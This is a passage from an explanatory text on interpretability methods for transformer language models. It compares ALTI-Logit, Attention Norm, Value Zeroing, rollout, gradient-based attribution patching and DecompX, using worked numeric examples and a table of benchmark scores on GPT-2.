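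A score is a single number, so it can't show which feature a token contributed. Suppose the model must choose between "is" and "are", and only the first entry of the final vector affects this choice. Token P adds (0, 10) and token Q adds (2, 0). Attention Norm gives P five times Q's score. With a residual vector of (3, 3), Value Zeroing gives P a distance of 0.21 and Q a distance of 0.01, even though only Q affects the verb. P may have contributed information about the topic, which the model might use for a later word or never use.

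This limitation applies to all four scores. Raw attention and rollout don't include the content of any vector, while Attention Norm reduces it to a length and Value Zeroing reduces it to an angle. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore checked their Value Zeroing results with value patching, which measures the effect on the prediction.

### ALTI-Logit

In their 2023 paper, Ferrando and colleagues connect contributions to a particular prediction. Their method, ALTI-Logit, uses the fact that a decoder's final vector is the sum of the vector that entered the first layer and everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks added. To get the logit of a word w, which is its score before the final softmax, the model multiplies this vector by that word's column U_w in the output matrix. (The formula leaves out the final normalization.) Multiplication distributes over addition, so each part of the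 sum has its own share of the logit. If T^l_j is the vector that position j adds to the last position through attention in layer l, it changes the logit by

Δ^l_j = T^l_j · U_w

The change is positive if the vector makes w more likely relative to other words and negative if it makes w less likely. To explain why the model predicted "has" rather than "have", we subtract the change for "have" from the change for "has". A vector that raises both logits equally then scores zero.

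The vector at position j in a middle layer already contains information from several input words. ALTI-Logit divides each change among them using the shares from ALTI, multiplied across the layers below. For example, suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the input word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, its score is

10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6

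The method then adds up the scores for all the layers. A simpler version, called Logit, skips the division and credits each change to the input word at that position.

After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 gave "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. ALTI-Logit correctly credited "report", while the gradient methods and the method that leaves words out did not.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the methods on 14 sets of sentences with known cues. They scored each method by the inverse of the cue's rank, so the highest possible score is 1. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2, averaged over similar sets.

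| Task | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Leaving words out | Gradient length | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun ("herself" or "himself") | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Verb number, BLiMP | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Verb number with misleading nouns | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Noun that suits a passive verb | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
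| "Even" and the word "ever" | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Who receives the object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

ALTI-Logit did best on verb number, where the cue was on average 4 to 16 tokens away. Logit did better when the cue was one or two tokens before the noun. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that accounting for context mixing is more useful over longer distances. The advantage isn't general, because both methods did worse than random scores on the "even" sentences.

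This test has the same weakness as cue alignment in BERT, because a method scores well for choosing the word a linguist would choose, whether or not the model relied on it. Ferrando and colleagues also found that in the largest GPT-2, the cue usually contributed less to the logit difference when the model chose the wrong word. We would expect this if the model uses the cue, but the cue's contribution is part of the sum that determines the model's choice, so the finding isn't fully independent evidence.

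They applied the same projection to cross-attention, using the German-to-English alignment test from Kobayashi and colleagues. For each English word, they looked for the German token that raised its logit most. The error rate was 26.0%, compared with 41.4% for Attention Norm and 48.6% for attention weights. Part of this improvement comes from specifying which English word to explain, since Attention Norm gives the same scores whichever word comes next. Attention Norm had already reached an error rate of 25.0% when researchers aligned the German tokens with the decoder's input word instead.

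ALTI-Logit also leaves part of the prediction unexplained because it doesn't divide the feed-forward blocks' additions among the input words. These blocks can affect grammar directly. Ferrando and colleagues found one component in GPT-2's last feed-forward block that consistently favoured singular verbs when the subject was singular.

### Gradients and patching

Gradients, patching and ALTI-Logit measure different effects on the prediction. A gradient gives the rate at which the prediction changes when a vector changes slightly. Patching measures how much the prediction changes when we replace the vector with one from another text. ALTI-Logit measures how much a vector from attention adds directly to the logit, without counting how later layers respond to it.

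Suppose a vector directly contributes 1.0 to the right word's logit, and later layers respond by lowering that logit by 0.9. Replacing the vector with one that has neither effect lowers the logit by only 0.1. Both 1.0 and 0.1 are correct measurements, the first of the layer's direct effect on the logit and the second of how much the final logit depends on the vector.

Patching every component of a large model separately is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion neuron values to test, each of which needs its own run. A gradient approximation needs only two forward runs and one backward run for all of them. It multiplies the difference between the old and new vectors by the gradient:

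estimated effect = (new vector − old vector) · gradient

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this estimate misses important components. One is when an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1. Suppose a token's attention score is 6 higher than that of the only other token, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If patching its key changes the difference to −6, the weight falls to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But the gradient at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03. Recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for later steps corrects this error, and takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

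The other situation is when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes the total from 0.1 to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues corrected errors by blocking gradients through one layer at a time. In two of the three worst errors they corrected, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect. The third component had no direct effect, so cancellation doesn't explain its error.

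Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to find components that are likely to be important, then patching those components to check. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate the chance that they missed an important one. Contribution scores could similarly be used to choose what to patch, though they would miss tokens that have an effect only through the attention weights.

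### Multiplying scores across layers

Even accurate scores for each layer can give the wrong result when multiplied together. Suppose that after layer 1, the vector at position j is (1, 1). Word A supplied (1, 0), which represents gender, and word B supplied (0, 1), which represents the topic. In layer 2, the target draws only on position j, through a head that passes on only the first entry. The target receives (1, 0), all of which came from A. But multiplying the two layers' scores gives A and B one half each, because each supplied half of the vector at j. The scores would be the same if the head passed on only the second entry, even though all the information would then come from B.

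*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes rollout as treating each attention matrix as a set of transition probabilities. In such a process, the next step depends only on the current position, not on what arrived there earlier. Rollout therefore assumes that every head takes the same mixture from position j, regardless of which features the head passes on. Using the layer-wise scores without multiplying them does not solve the problem, because it treats position j in a middle layer as if it still held only input word j.

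The problem affects any score combined with rollout, including Attention Norm and Value Zeroing. Value Zeroing includes the effect of the feed-forward block within a layer, but its score doesn't record which feature changed. ALTI-Logit has the same problem below the layer where it calculates a logit change. In the "upon" example, if the half of the first vector that came from "upon" has nothing to do with "time", "upon" should get none of the 10 logits instead of 5.

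*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) adds that rollout sums over all paths, which can let many weak or mixed signals accumulate and make the result noisy.

For a pair of heads, researchers can check whether the second is able to read what the first writes. The primer describes a measure that uses each head's combined value and output matrix, W = W_V W_O:

composition = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

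If the first head writes only to the second entry of a vector and the second head reads only the first entry, W₁W₂ is zero and so is the measure. A high value shows that the second head could pass on the first head's output, but not that it did so for a particular text. The measure also leaves out the feed-forward blocks between the heads.

DecompX carries each input word's vector through all the layers instead of multiplying scores, so it would give A all the credit in the gender example. But it also holds the attention weights fixed, so it would give S no credit for keeping W's contribution small.
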